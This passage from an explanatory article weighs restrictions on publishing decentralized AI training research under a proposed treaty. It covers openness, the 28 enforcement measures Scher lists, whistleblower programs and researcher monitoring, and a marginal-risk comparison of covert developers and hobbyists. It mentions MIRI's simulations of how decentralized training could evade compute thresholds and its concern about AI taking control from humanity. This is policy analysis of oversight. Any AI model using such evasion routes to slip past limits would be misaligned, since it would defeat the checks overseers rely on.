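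Openness also helps the people who want to regulate AI. Epoch AI could estimate how far decentralized training might grow, and MIRI could simulate how well it might evade thresholds, because developers had published their bandwidth, failure rates and test scores. If this research became secret, governments would know much less about what was possible and would lose a source of evidence about violations. Scher notes that nuclear inspectors routinely study the scientific literature for signs of undeclared work, and suggests that inspectors could monitor public AI research in the same way.

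This is a strong reason to prefer reviewing research over banning its publication, at least while the field is far behind the frontier. A confidential review could still give governments much of the information, but outside researchers would not be able to check whether a developer's claims are true.

### Checking that researchers comply

A research ban would be harder to verify than a limit on chips, because experiments can be very small. Scher cites a study of the new techniques behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these techniques using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Eight H100s is half of what a group could own under the draft treaty without declaring it. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

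Proving that an idea works at scale takes more hardware, because many techniques succeed in small experiments and then fail in large ones. Even DiLoCo's results changed with scale, since infrequent exchanges did more harm to the larger of Prime Intellect's two test models. Researchers developing a method for very large models would therefore need more hardware as they made progress, which would make them easier to detect.

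Scher lists 28 measures that could help enforce research limits, and considers three kinds of violator:

| Possible violator | Most relevant measures |
|---|---|
| A government with a secret project | whistleblowers and intelligence gathering |
| A known organization, such as OpenAI or Prime Intellect | automated review of its code, resident auditors and review before publication |
| Independent researchers with few resources | monitoring of public research, legal penalties and interviews |

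He proposes that researchers at known organizations register their plans before starting and submit their results for review before publishing. Registration would mostly prevent accidental violations, and would leave deliberate violators with fewer excuses. Software could do much of the reviewing to avoid long delays. This would still be a large change for open-source developers, who often publish code as they write it. A project like Hivemind might need a review for every code update.

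Whistleblowing would be cheaper and less intrusive. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report violations 10–30% of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar program could reveal a secret project with many employees, but it would do less to catch one person working alone.

The measures for monitoring researchers are more troubling. The website's *Article IX*, on enforcing the research limits, would let inspectors track the jobs and whereabouts of people who have worked on restricted topics. The November version still allows monitoring of jobs but no longer mentions whereabouts. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI research. The number would be far larger if it included everyone with the skills to contribute to an open-source training library, and many contributors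 to such projects use only an online alias.

Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials could do damage by applying the rules badly. He is unsure how easy it would be to verify compliance with research limits. He also expects AI systems to do much, perhaps all, of the research by the time any treaty takes effect. Small models that run on home computers would be particularly hard to detect, so tracking human researchers could become much less useful.

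### How much risk publication adds

Whether a ban is worth these drawbacks depends on how much risk publication adds, known as its marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing it: identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defenses, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily new defenses could deal with the added risk, and state the uncertainties. They designed these steps for misuse of open models, but the steps also work for published training methods.

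Whether publishing the methods should be restricted depends on who reads them. The table shows how the steps apply to a government or wealthy company that wants to train a powerful model in secret, and to a hobbyist with a gaming computer.

| Step | Capable covert developer | Hobbyist |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | secretly training a model above a legal limit | training a dangerous model at home or with other volunteers |
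| Existing risk | can build a secret data center and hire experts | can download and modify a capable open model |
| Existing defenses | chip tracking, intelligence gathering, whistleblowers | lack of computing power |
| Risk that publication adds | saves time and research costs | provides knowledge the hobbyist lacks, but no additional chips |
| New defenses | better chip tracking and whistleblower programs | action against the organizers of an illegal public run |
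| Main uncertainty | whether the methods work at frontier scale | whether training becomes cheap enough for home computers |

A covert developer gains relatively little from publication. An organization that can buy billions of dollars' worth of chips can also pay people to reinvent DiLoCo, and it has little use for most of the volunteer projects' other software. Publication still saves it some work and failed experiments, and may let it employ fewer people, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers.

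A hobbyist learns far more from the published methods but doesn't have enough chips to use them alone, and joining a volunteer run would make the training public.

Publication probably makes the most difference to groups between these two, such as a small company or a university laboratory with a few hundred data-center chips at different sites. They have useful hardware but can't afford a research team to develop the software. They also have the most to gain from legitimate use, so a ban that stopped a few dangerous projects among them would stop many more harmless ones.

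So far, the marginal-risk test gives little support for banning publication, but it has limits that matter here. Kapoor and colleagues write that it can't weigh the added risk against the benefits and doesn't account for dangers nobody has thought of. They also chose not to consider scenarios in which AI takes control from humanity, which are MIRI's main concern. Someone who believes that the next large advance could lead to human extinction may accept a ban with serious drawbacks, even if it reduces that risk only slightly.

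Even on MIRI's assumptions, research on decentralized training is less important to restrict than research on more efficient training methods, which Article VIII restricts in a separate clause. Unlike decentralized training, those methods would reduce the number of chips a developer needs.
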